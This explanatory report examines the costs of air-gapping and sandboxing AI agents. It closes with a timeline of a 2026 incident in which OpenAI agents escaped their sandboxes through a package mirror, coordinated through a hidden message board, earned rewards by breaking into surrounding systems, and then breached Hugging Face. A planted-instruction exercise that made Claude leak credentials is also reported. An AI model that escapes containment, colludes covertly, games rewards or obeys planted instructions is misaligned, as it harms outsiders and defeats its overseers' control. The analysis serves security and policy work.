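Testers have to decide whether to give an agent the internet access it would have in use. For coding and writing tasks, the case for restricting access is strong because the answers are online. In *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can write software documentation. They accept that internet access can help with such work in ordinary use, but they removed it because agents had retrieved the original change the task was made from in 31% of runs on an earlier version of the benchmark. Live websites also change or go down between runs, which makes scores hard to compare.

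Jain prefers tests built from private code, where agents can keep their usual tools without finding the answer online. Jain argues that tests should allow broad access when they are meant to measure the use of outside information.

Deciding whether to restrict network access is harder for tests of hacking ability. A real attacker can look up known flaws, download tools and try one target after another. A sealed test removes these options, so a low score may only mean that the model lacked the information, tools or targets it needed. But a model with open access can attack people who never agreed to take part, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

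A hacking test without internet access has to supply its own targets. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying the flaws on the market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. At that rate, the flaws for a 20-flaw benchmark would cost $1–2 million. When Canal raised this with one leading AI company, it replied that its model could simply use the open internet to find new flaws itself.

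Letting a model search the internet for software flaws would be cheaper for the tester than buying one, but it could harm outsiders. An open connection lets the model try what it finds on systems that other people are using. The tester could avoid this by supplying a downloaded copy of a program during setup and then disconnecting the sandbox. A purchased flaw also makes the result easier to interpret, because the tester knows that there is something to find and can tell whether the model found it. If a model searches the internet and finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether the model was weak or the targets had no flaws.

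Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that tighter sandboxes help but it is hard to build one that will contain a system much smarter than its builders. If Chan is right, testing a very capable model without network access is less safe than it looks. Testing it with network access is even less safe, because the model can reach outsiders without escaping first.

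## What does a full air gap cost an organisation?

An organisation that wants a full air gap has to own everything its agents use, including the hardware that runs the model. Its staff have to inspect every update they bring in, and work on site without outside services. An office running a small model may be able to use a computer it already has. Facilities that could protect the largest models from hostile states would cost tens of billions of dollars.

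### What has to be inside

Shakudo, which sells AI software, paraphrases a strict definition of an air gap from NIST, the US standards institute: two systems have no physical connection, and data moves between them only by hand. A sandbox that calls its model over the internet is therefore not air-gapped, even if it can reach nothing else.

To upgrade the date library behind such a gap, the organisation needs the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the accelerator chips that run them, the new version of the library and the guide to its changes, all inside the isolated network. VIDIZMO's *Air-Gapped AI*, another vendor's guide, adds the search index, the application and its database. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) proposes a set-up of this kind for military analysts, who compare images with technical manuals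 that can be hundreds of pages long. The analysts are not allowed to send classified images or doctrine over outside networks, so the manuals and the model must both be on the offline system.

Some environments that are meant to be isolated still have outside connections. In 2026, OpenAI had switched off internet access for some of its sandboxes, but its models got out through a package service that the sandboxes could still reach. Security expert Junade Ali called this "indirect access to the internet" in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). Test environments used by Anthropic and Meta also gave models access to real systems by mistake, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

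### Hardware and older models

Cloud customers share machines, so each pays only for what it uses. An air-gapped organisation has to buy enough hardware for its busiest hour and leave some of it idle the rest of the time. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that armed forces would have to rely on commercial regional data centres or build a private cloud comparable in size to Microsoft's Azure.

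*EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a smaller model that runs on the user's existing machine and, according to its developer, matches OpenAI's GPT-5 on military tasks. The developer also estimates that a user who gives a cloud-hosted agent 25 tasks each workday would pay $6,273 a year, or about $1 a task. At that rate, a local model would save a hundred users about $627,000 a year in cloud fees. The organisation would still have to pay for local machines and the people who maintain them, and *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) describes the upfront investment as significant.

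An organisation that doesn't train its own models also has to wait for a supplier to install one. Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 into an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies after 18 months of work. By then the public had been using GPT-4 for more than a year, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4o, the same month.

### Updates, staff and faults

Behind an air gap, somebody outside has to download a new date library and everything it depends on, check the files and carry them in on a disk. Somebody inside then adds them to the package mirror. If a dependency is missing, the agent has to wait for the next delivery, whereas an agent with an allowlist that includes the package registry would have downloaded the missing file in seconds.

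Checking the files properly takes both software and staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most secure AI facilities, requires all outside data to be held in a separate staging area. Software there screens text, code, images, audio and video for content designed to attack AI models, and people review what it flags. According to the draft, even the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The organisation would therefore pay for screening that could miss the most dangerous files.

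A data diode, a device that physically lets data through in only one direction, can deliver some of the updates that staff would otherwise carry in on disk, and nothing can leave by the same link. Under NIST's definition this isn't quite an air gap, because the transfer is automatic. Ordinary downloads also need replies from the receiving end, so engineers have to use transfer methods that don't need replies and find another way to check that a file arrived intact.

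Security patches take the same slow route. The delay poses more risk from an agent inside than from attackers on the internet, who can't connect to the machines. The agent may be able to break out of its sandbox by exploiting a published flaw that has already been patched elsewhere.

Faults take longer to trace because a supplier's engineers can't log in remotely, and staff may need approval before sending out an error log. In a large cluster, expensive chips may sit idle in the meantime. The think tank FAI notes that the cost of lost computing time already complicates decisions about how to contain and recover from security incidents in AI data centres.

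A full air gap also restricts how staff work. Under the draft standard, the rooms that house the isolated network have radio shielding, interlocking doors, and no windows unless safety rules require them. Staff can't bring in wireless devices or hold video calls. Only people with the highest level of vetting may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times, so even a repair that one person could do takes up two people's time.

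### RAND's five levels

The draft standard's name comes from a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND. The report focuses on weights because a thief who copies them can use the model almost without restraint. Each security level (SL) describes the attackers a developer could withstand, from people with little skill and few resources at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5. Nevo explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that SL2 would stop professional attackers looking for an easy target but not cybercrime syndicates or insiders.

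Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 design is meant to withstand an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It has an outer network with no external connections, which can span several sites joined by encrypted links. Inside that network are enclaves that hold the weights and run the model, each in a single building. AI models run experiments on confined machines in the outer network, so messages between an agent and its model have to cross the enclave's border, where hardware caps the rate at which data can leave.

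If the weights take up 2 TB and the cap is one megabit per second, copying the weights out would take about six months. The same link can carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for a few hundred agents but gives 10,000 agents only two words a second each. If the developer raises the cap tenfold, each of the 10,000 agents gets 20 words a second, but someone could copy the weights out in under three weeks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's reasoning from its replies before they leave the enclave. They acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs the developer needs.

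The cap on transfers between enclaves makes it hard to train one model at several sites. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted disks, and the draft leaves open whether training could work that way. Programmers also can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code there has to be tested and signed first.

Much of this takes years to prepare. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) wanted US developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. The 2026 draft aims for developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It concentrates on buildings, chips and other items that developers can't add quickly. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, likewise argues that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper.

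Nevo's figure of "tens of billions in funding" is for full-scale SL5 facilities that the US government would own and run with private partners. It is an order-of-magnitude estimate in a policy proposal and isn't based on a costed design. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot sites that run trained models but don't do the main training.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that run finished models but don't train them, use data diodes and could be built now with proven technology. Because the sites have limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed inside, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints limit more general use. Training is harder to isolate because researchers keep changing the code and bringing in data.

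Protecting a developer's research ideas would disrupt daily work even more than protecting its model weights, because weights are large files that can stay on a few servers, while someone can reveal an idea in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to such ideas. The lowest two levels add little work. The top two could mean isolated sites, separate teams that don't know each other's results, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help.

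### Does better AI make offline work more expensive?

As AI tools improve, engineers lose more by working without them. If a tool lets an engineer do *s* times as much work, taking it away reduces that engineer's output by a fraction 1 − 1/*s*. Output falls by about 9% if the tool added 10%, and by two thirds if it tripled the work. By this argument, an air gap that only annoyed programmers ten years ago could become too expensive for a company with competitors.

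An AI developer could keep its best tool by running its own model inside the gap. Thiergart and colleagues design for this case, and their main example is a developer whose models do most of its AI research. In coding tests by Dan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 solved almost every task when its only connection was to its model, which also supports this approach.

But those tests used prepared sandboxes, whereas a research team keeps needing new packages and data. Engineers also use tools from other companies. Each supplier would have to agree to install its product inside the air-gapped network, and the developer would have to find hardware for it and keep it up to date. With dozens of these products, the work could outweigh the benefit.

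A developer can't sell access to a model that runs only on an isolated network, because the network has no outside connections. If the developer puts a second copy on ordinary servers, a thief can steal the weights from those servers instead. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the most advanced models to come increasingly from internal research, which would reduce the revenue lost to isolation. For a developer that depends on selling its best model, that lost revenue could easily exceed the cost of the building.

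The reply is therefore convincing for a model that the developer keeps for internal research, but weak for one it wants to sell. The reply also doesn't help a bank or ministry that has no model of its own. Such an organisation can use only models that suppliers will let it install, and it falls further behind whenever a better one appears elsewhere.

### The calls for air-gapped testing in July 2026

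After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, several security specialists called for air-gapped testing of the most capable models. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, argued that agents will look for weaknesses in each layer of containment until they reach their objective, and said that "air-gapping now kind of isn't optional anymore" (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said developers should "definitely" consider air-gapping as part of their responsibility to the public.

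Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos also wanted such tests to be completely cut off from the internet, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that high-security tests normally put the sandbox behind a data diode. Keirstead saw no need for the agents to reach a package service, because they could ask a person, or another agent outside the test, to put the packages in a location they could read but not change.

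Having a person handle package requests would have closed the route that OpenAI's models used. It would be practical for a test with a few hundred runs, but much less so for training. One DeepSeek cluster starts about 3 million sandboxes a day. If one in a thousand asked for a missing package and a person spent two minutes on each request, the work would take 100 hours a day, or about a dozen people's working hours. Giving the job to another agent would be cheaper, but that agent would need an outside connection, and the agents under test could try to manipulate it through their requests.

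Others in the industry want less isolation. Dan Lahav runs Irregular, a company that tests AI models and whose configuration errors had let some of them onto the internet. He told Insurance Journal that testers have to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", and has suggested controlled internet access for certain models. The need for realism is a better reason to improve the copy of the internet inside the test than to put outsiders at risk.

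OpenAI's most advanced models now use a stored copy of the web during training instead of the live internet, Kitson (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this setup an "offline world", but agents that the company set to attack its boundaries still found new paths to the internet. Those paths depended on some kind of connection, which a true air gap would not have.

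### What a gap leaves unprotected

A working air gap stops an agent from attacking outsiders over a network and stops a thief from copying the weights over one. A thief can still bribe an employee or smuggle out a disk, which is why the SL5 draft covers vetting staff and securing doors at length.

An air gap does not prevent harm inside the isolated network. An agent could sabotage research, delete shared data or attack another machine on the network, and if the network spans several sites, it could do a lot of damage without reaching the internet. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that turn against their developer as a type of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to such models. Agents behind an air gap therefore still need sandboxes, with most of the costs that sandboxes have elsewhere.

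Files that cross the gap can also do harm. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) list planted instructions among the risks of cloud-hosted models, but a document that staff carry in on a disk can contain the same instructions. The agent may then follow them, though it can't send stolen data straight to the attacker. Files also leave, because an organisation usually wants to use what its agents produce. If an agent writes a program with a hidden flaw and the reviewers miss it, staff will carry the program out and install it on machines connected to the internet.

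## Why do many users and companies run agents without a sandbox?

Running an agent without a sandbox is usually the easiest option. Several popular coding agents run without one by default, and many users have never thought about changing that. Those who add a sandbox have to spend time setting it up and fixing whatever it breaks. Computing overhead is a minor reason, since a sandbox slows most jobs by only a few per cent.

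### What one survey found

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people to find out what discourages programmers from using sandboxes. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) currently used a sandbox, 7 (10.3%) had stopped using one and 35 (51.5%) had never used one.

The 35 could give more than one reason. Twenty-one of them (60%) had never considered a sandbox, 11 knew of no good option, 9 (25.7%) thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort, and 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Most sandbox products for agents are new, which may explain why 11 knew of no good option. Docker, for example, released its sandbox for agents only in January 2026.

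Seven of the 35 said that their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. Counting them as sandbox users would raise the share from 38% to 49%. But some of them may have had no working sandbox, because 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, whose built-in sandbox is off until the user turns it on.

The sample was also small and unusual. Prasakis recruited people from a professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and online forums at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects real adoption to be well below 38% and treats the results as anecdotal. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Prasakis wanted the results to guide the design of a new sandbox and wrote the answers people could choose from, which may have steered them towards problems that a better product could solve. Still, more than twice as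 many people had never considered a sandbox as had judged it not worth the effort, a gap wide enough to take seriously.

The 33 current and former users reported mostly practical problems. Eight had trouble with networking, eight had to set up their tools, settings and logins from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow. Nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulties, but six of the seven who had stopped said the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

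These problems come up in ordinary work. Suppose the agent has fixed the date bug and the developer wants to check the result in a browser. The program runs inside the sandbox and the browser runs outside it, so the sandbox has to forward a network port between them. Three of the five microVM products that Prasakis tested could do this only if the user had named the port before starting the sandbox. If the dates still look wrong, the developer may want to paste a screenshot into the conversation with the agent, which only SideKernel allowed. Neither problem is serious, but a developer might run into both several times a day.

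### Permission prompts

Without a sandbox, the user's main protection is often the permission prompt. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. In the bug-fixing job, the developer might have to approve running the tests, editing a file, installing the date library and running the tests again. The agent waits at each prompt until the developer answers.

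Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so users get used to saying yes. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and noticed it within weeks of the launch. By the company's count, users approved about 93% of prompts, and 97% in a later count. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve most safe commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, one permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

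The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user and may have been less careful. This doesn't easily explain why refusals fell during a session, since the testers had just as little to lose at the start. The fall fits approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, and an agent that can run any Python program can do almost anything the user can. These figures cover only Anthropic's own product, and Anthropic published them to justify replacing prompts with another system, so it had an interest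 in showing that prompts work badly.

Experienced users let the agent approve its own actions about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. This saves them from judging every command, but they have to notice that the agent is going wrong in time to stop it.

Prompts also don't help if the user trusts the wrong instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a task to run in Claude Code. The task mixed routine steps with an instruction to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The colleague ran it, and in 24 of 25 repeat runs Claude sent the credentials because the request appeared to come from its own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outbound connections would have stopped this. Outsiders also reported three flaws that let a malicious project run code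 before Claude Code showed the user any prompt.

### When does a sandbox save time?

A sandbox can replace most permission prompts, because the agent can safely run many commands inside it without asking. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones. Both figures come from the vendors, which gave no sample sizes or descriptions of the agents' work.

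Whether a sandbox saves time overall depends on how long the user spends on prompts. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day, which fits Anthropic's estimate of dozens or hundreds, and spends 15 seconds on each. That takes 25 minutes a day, and an 84% reduction in prompts would save 21 of them. If the sandbox takes two hours to set up and five minutes a day to maintain, for example to add a missing site to the allowlist, the developer gains 16 minutes a day and recovers the set-up time in eight working days. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

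| Developer | Time spent on prompts per day | Time saved by the sandbox | Gain after upkeep | Working days to recover set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 100 prompts; sandbox removes 84% | 25 min | 21 min | 16 min | 8 |
| Reads 100 prompts; sandbox removes 40% | 25 min | 10 min | 5 min | 24 |
| Reads 20 prompts; sandbox removes 84% | 5 min | 4.2 min | −0.8 min | never |
| Clicks through 100 prompts in 3 seconds each; sandbox removes 84% | 5 min | 4.2 min | −0.8 min | never |
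| Has switched prompts off | 0 min | 0 min | −5 min | never |

If each prompt takes 15 seconds and the sandbox removes 84% of them, it saves as much time as its upkeep takes only if the developer would otherwise see about 24 prompts a day. The sandbox saves the most time for people who read every prompt. Those who click through without reading, or have switched prompts off, need the protection more but lose time by using it. This may be why a quarter of Prasakis's non-users thought a sandbox wasn't worth the effort.

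The table doesn't include the time the agent spends waiting. If a prompt appears just as the developer leaves for an hour's lunch, the work stops for an hour. A sandbox is therefore worth more to people who leave agents running unattended, unless they have already switched the prompts off.

Anthropic now offers another way to avoid prompts, called auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user didn't authorise. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans. It needs no set-up, so users who want fewer interruptions have much less reason to turn on the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

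The classifier is much better than the testers at spotting dangerous commands, and blocked 89% of those in the experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. Anthropic mostly compares the classifier with people answering prompts or with agents that have no safeguards, so its results don't show that a classifier can replace a sandbox.

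A sandbox and a classifier also stop different things. If the network is off, a malicious date package can't upload the developer's files, even if the classifier labels its command harmless. But a sandbox has to let the agent change the project's own files, so it wouldn't block a command that deletes a day's unsaved work, which a classifier may flag. In May 2026 Anthropic described auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". Three months later it made auto mode the default but left Claude Code's sandbox off.

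### What the main coding agents do by default

People who have never considered a sandbox will probably keep their agent's default settings, which vary widely between products. The table covers agents that run on the user's own computer. It draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes*, Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, and documentation from Anthropic and from Zed, a code editor with its own agent.

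| Agent | Sandbox at the start | Where sandboxed commands can write | Network access in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | Project and temporary folders | Off |
| Zed's agent | On | Project folders | Off |
| Cursor | On for commands that can run in it | Project and temporary folders | Common package and code sites |
| Claude Code | Off | Project and temporary folders | Asks about each new site |
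| GitHub Copilot | Off | Depends on the policy in force | Open |
| Gemini CLI (on macOS) | Off | Project folder | Open |

The Cursor row describes Cursor's recommended mode. SpaceX has since renamed the product Grok Build, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026).

Turning a sandbox on doesn't necessarily protect private files. By default, Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all let sandboxed commands read many files outside the project. A malicious date package could read the developer's login keys in any of the three. In Gemini CLI it could also send them anywhere, because the network is open. Cursor would block a connection to an unknown server. Claude Code would ask the user whether to allow it or, in auto mode, leave the decision to the classifier.

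There is little direct evidence of how much a default changes adoption. Betts and colleagues report that a third of requests to Cursor ran in the sandbox on systems that supported it, but that was before May 2026, when Cursor made a mode with sandboxing its recommended default. A figure from after the change would help show how much the default matters. A default would almost certainly matter for the 21 people in Prasakis's survey who had never considered a sandbox, since they would have had one without doing anything.

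Users also have to leave the sandbox on. With Codex's settings, the agent can't install a new date library without asking for network access, and a developer who gets many such requests may give the agent full access to stop them. Copilot's default policy, by contrast, permits common tasks such as installing packages and pushing changes to a shared repository, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*. Users then have little reason to switch the sandbox off, but the sandbox does little to stop data from leaving.

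Cursor's allowlist is a sensible compromise for everyday programming. It lets the agent install a library without asking the user for approval, but blocks connections to unlisted servers. Like Anthropic's default list, however, it includes some very broad entries, such as all of Google's cloud APIs.

When Cursor's engineers first tested their sandbox, agents kept retrying a blocked command without asking for the access it needed. The agents recovered much better once the engineers changed the error messages to name the restriction.

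Most of these products let a command run outside the sandbox if it can't run inside. In Claude Code, the agent can retry a failed command without the sandbox if the user or the classifier approves. If the user has switched prompts off, the retry runs with no check. Some programs, including Docker, may not work in Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic suggests listing them as exceptions. These programs then run with the user's full access, so an agent that can control Docker may do a lot of damage even with the sandbox on.

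The operating system can also make sandboxing difficult. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't work on Windows unless the user runs the agent inside Windows' Linux subsystem, and Copilot's sandbox needs a recent version of Windows 11 with a particular update. About a third of the agent users in Prasakis's survey used Windows, so these limits are a common problem. On Linux, users may have to install extra software before they can use Claude Code's sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, which keeps the agent working but may leave a user who asked for a sandbox without one.

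### How companies decide

A company can set up the sandbox centrally instead of relying on each employee to turn it on. If 500 developers each spent the two hours assumed earlier, set-up would take 1,000 hours. A specialist who spent 100 hours on a shared configuration would save most of that time. The specialist's team would then have to handle requests for exceptions, because different projects need different sites and tools.

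Several vendors now let administrators enforce such a configuration. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) released a preview of Copilot's local sandbox with rules that a company can apply to all its computers. In September GitHub (2026) extended central control to Copilot in the JetBrains programming tools, where a company's restrictions override the user's settings. Administrators of Claude Code can set the program not to start if its sandbox isn't working. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff allows Codex to run only in the two sandboxed modes, so employees can't choose the mode with full access.

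Vendors also name some of the companies that use their protections. Betts and colleagues list the chip maker Nvidia among the customers for Cursor's sandbox. Anthropic names Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and the payroll company Gusto, which adopted it because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers to switch off the checks. The last two examples concern auto mode's classifier, which a company may use with or without a sandbox. The vendors also chose which customers to mention, so the examples don't show how common sandboxes are among companies. Prasakis's survey doesn't either, because it asked people about their own habits, not their employers' rules.

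A sandbox can also interfere with a company's other security measures. Many companies install software on employees' computers to detect suspicious activity. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, customers' security teams found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of the agent's actions afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A security team that has to show auditors what happens on every computer might reasonably prefer to run the agent outside a sandbox so that it can monitor it.

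Reliability was another problem. At first, all of Cowork ran in the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user couldn't ask the agent what was wrong. Anthropic moved the program that directs the agent out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. The company says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and sites the code can reach.

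### The growing cost of going without agents

A company can come to accept access that it once thought too dangerous. Anthropic says that in May 2025 it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, but that a year later such access was routine and had made its developers more productive.

Anthropic considers both how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It believes better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown with agents' abilities and access. Agents can also now do work that used to require a person or a whole team, so a company that doesn't use them gives up more than before. Anthropic concludes that the balance now favours using agents, as long as developers can make the products safe.

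A company that rejected one agent may accept a later one even if the expected loss is higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first agent would save the company $500 a year and has a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is $1,000, so the company turns it down. A later agent would save $50,000 a year. It has only a 0.2% chance of causing serious damage, but because it has wider access, that damage would be $1 million. The expected loss has doubled to $2,000, but the agent is now clearly worth using because it saves far more than that.

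If a sandbox could limit the damage to $100,000, the expected loss would fall to $200, so the sandbox would be worth up to $1,800 a year. That justifies buying a cheap one, but it is small next to the $50,000 that the agent saves. A manager who asks only whether the agent is worth having will say yes with or without the sandbox, and may never consider whether to add one. For a company that couldn't survive a $1 million loss, the sandbox is worth much more than the reduction in expected loss.

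The weak point in this reasoning is the probability of failure, which varies with the situation and is hard to estimate for events that have rarely happened. Claude rarely gives away credentials in ordinary work, but it did so in 24 of 25 runs when the instruction appeared to come from its user. Anthropic puts firm limits on the possible damage, and in April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the possible damage too great. A company that grants wide access as Anthropic does, but without the same limits, takes on a much larger risk.

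## How did OpenAI's isolation fail in 2026, and what did the company do at each warning?

In 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package mirror that the company had installed so that the agents wouldn't need internet access. Staff first saw signs of trouble in late May, and OpenAI reports no action in response. They saw another sign on 27 June, but the company left the test running. After a third sign on 5 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI cut off outbound access on 20 July, 55 days after the agents first reached the internet.

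### The original design

Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Each training or test run had its own container, where the agent could use tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI set the network limits separately, and they varied with the job. Agents that needed software got it from the mirror, a product called Artifactory that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Some could also read web pages through a central service called WebCache, while others had no internet access.

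OpenAI says the design balanced security and usefulness, given the threats it knew about at the time. The company wanted to keep agents away from forbidden sites and to trace each connection to the model that made it. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated", and it was stricter than the default settings of most coding agents.

The weak point was the mirror, which had its own internet connection, like other mirrors that fetch packages on demand. Every agent that could install software could send it requests, and an agent that could make it fetch something other than a package could reach the internet. Many runs also used the same login. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review, the mirror didn't keep its users' activity separate, so agents could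 notice what agents in other containers were downloading.

### May: blocked tasks and a first way out

The trouble began in training, where the isolation made some tasks impossible. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its sandbox couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to make the mirror open an outside connection. It failed, but it left a file on the mirror. Four days later another agent, which was missing a file of protein data, left a note there asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, so agents that were supposed to work alone could exchange messages.

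Both channels that OpenAI had left open for useful work, the mirror and WebCache, failed on 26 May. Agents made the mirror connect to the internet for them, partly by using information from the message board. Within two hours, agents in a separate research job had used WebCache to write to an outside site. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed, created a repository on the site and set up a program there to relay their traffic. OpenAI has found no link between this second episode and the July breach.

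Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI hasn't said which team this was, whom it told or what it decided to do. The team may have seen only a few odd transcripts among a very large number, but even one unauthorised connection from a sandbox meant to have no internet access shows that the boundary has failed.

Leaving the gap open also affected the model that later led the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. It was in training while agents had the message board and the route to the internet. In a later review, OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards during this training by breaking into the systems around them. One agent, asked to recreate a program, found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got credit for the task. Such probing became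 more common during one of the model's training runs. OpenAI was testing the model by July.

### 27 June: the alert that didn't stop the test

By late June OpenAI was testing the model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent is given a flaw in real software and must use it to break in and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the most the models could do.

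On 26 June agents in this test gained administrator rights over the mirror. The next day a security tool reported that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the mirror as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) lists this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

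OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is expected to set off security alerts, so an engineer who has traced an alert to such a test may see no need to investigate further. The staff also seem not to have known that the agents had become administrators the day before, since OpenAI describes finding that out only in July. But they knew that agents in separate sandboxes were communicating and were using a shared server to reach other machines, neither of which was part of the test.

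### 5 to 8 July: a repair that lasted about a day

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the mirror. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account and programs that had been added to the service and could run commands, which meant that someone had taken over the whole service. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the early hours of 6 July they had a rebuilt mirror running. New jobs no longer received the shared login, and the responders had blocked the functions the agents had exploited and limited the kinds of request agents could make. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory.

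This was a quick and competent response to a break-in on one server. But according to OpenAI, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. The company's own responders had seen the board eight days earlier, and the other team had seen it in May. Had the leaders known, they would have had reason to ask why the agents kept looking for a way out and what else they could reach, as well as which flaw they had used. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that rebuilding the mirror also happened to wipe the board. This removed the clearest sign of the problem from the running system.

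OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models choosing forbidden strategies for hard tasks.

The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At most about a day later, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt mirror. The repair had stopped three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, but the mirror was still connected to the internet and still took requests from agents, and the agents found other, previously unknown flaws in it. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

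On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its container tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it, but the agent then got out through the package mirror, which was an exception to those controls.

### 11 to 13 July: the breach of Hugging Face

METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 of those later took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

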